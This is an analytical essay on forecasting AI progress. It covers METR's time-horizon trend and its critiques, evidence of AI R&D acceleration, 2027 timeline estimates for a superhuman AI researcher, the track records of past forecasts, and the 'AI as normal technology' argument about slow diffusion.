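By late 2026, forecasters could measure AI itself, so they had much less need to reason from household appliances. The evaluation nonprofit METR gives models tasks that people have also attempted. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The best models managed about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

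If that pace continued, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours after 6.2 more doublings, or around October 2028. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make METR's horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although the available data did not allow a test of one possible bias, that stronger people attempted the harder tasks.

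However, multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. The tenfold step from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive and the recent part more so, since the leading models had passed this easy range by 2025.

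A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI. If both doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag the extrapolation by about 18 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October, which would mean the lag is getting longer.

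Judgment is harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR, which rated models "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design a year earlier, now rates the newest ones "borderline above" it. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures after reasoning models appeared in 2024, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

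### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, used to rely heavily on METR's horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies, because nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

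Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had a more direct estimate. METR had examined Anthropic from the inside and concluded that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* converts these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 2^0.8. Under even the most aggressive version of the researchers' August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance.

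All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. That means an AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers. Their methods give these dates, with Kurzweil's added for comparison:

| Basis | What arrives | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher | July or September 2027 |
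| Staff reports of how much AI helps them | Superhuman AI researcher | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Superhuman AI researcher | Late 2027 |
| Full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7-fold speed-up | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 |
| Kurzweil's computing costs and brain estimate | Human-level AI | 2029 |

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Most people define AGI by a lower standard than that, so Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, which many researchers once thought far too early, is now later than some well-informed forecasts.

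The agreement among the methods is weaker support than it looks because they draw on overlapping evidence, much of it about one company. Outsiders also cannot check the most important part of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

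The acceleration is also recent. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's assessment, which compared progress since October 2025 with the 19 months before that. Extrapolating from one year carries the same kind of risk as Kurzweil's extrapolation from the mobile phone to the web. Unlike Kurzweil, however, METR measured AI research itself and looked for signs of something like Allen's brake. It found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.

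### How recent forecasts have done

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were furthest off. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem like a Millennium Prize Problem until about 2054. Todd was more bullish than most, but he still forecast a score of only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September.

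Other scorecards are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a survey of forecasts for that year's benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where models beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario, and later revised that figure to 75 percent. Their scenario had overestimated the pace of progress, which most people underestimated.

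It is hard to tell even whether a forecast was too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

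A run of underestimates is a good reason not to dismiss short timelines as hype. It doesn't show that current forecasts are also too late, since many forecasters have already moved their dates earlier in response. It doesn't support the lag charts either, because Kurzweil could be right about 2029 even if every adoption time he plotted were wrong.

### Slow diffusion, slow impact

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from the history of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if AI methods improve quickly. They distinguish progress in methods from the development of useful applications, and both from adoption by people and institutions. The later stages depend on how quickly organizations, laws and habits change. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric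 motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them.

The argument does not depend on AI being weak. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people who came to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood their view.

One reply is that AI is already spreading unusually fast. Todd reports that AI assisted 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4 percent. But more than nine-tenths of tasks were still done without AI, and Todd agrees that, as most forecasters predicted, AI has not had large effects on output and employment. So far the economic record fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well.

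The stronger reply is that AI can speed up AI research even if only a handful of companies adopt it. Their staff build the technology and have strong incentives to use it. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that this is happening while most of the economy is unchanged. Slow adoption in hospitals or courts would do little to delay AGI, except by reducing the revenue that pays for research.

The two sides also disagree about what would happen after AGI arrives. An AI that could do nearly any office job could redesign workflows, write the missing software and train staff, which is much of the work that made earlier technologies slow to bring benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that hospitals would still need regulators' approval and patients' trust, and more intelligence doesn't necessarily speed up either. Past diffusion lags are reasonable evidence of how long approval and trust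 take, because they include the time people took to grant them. They are weaker evidence about delays caused by a shortage of skilled workers, because AGI would relieve that shortage.
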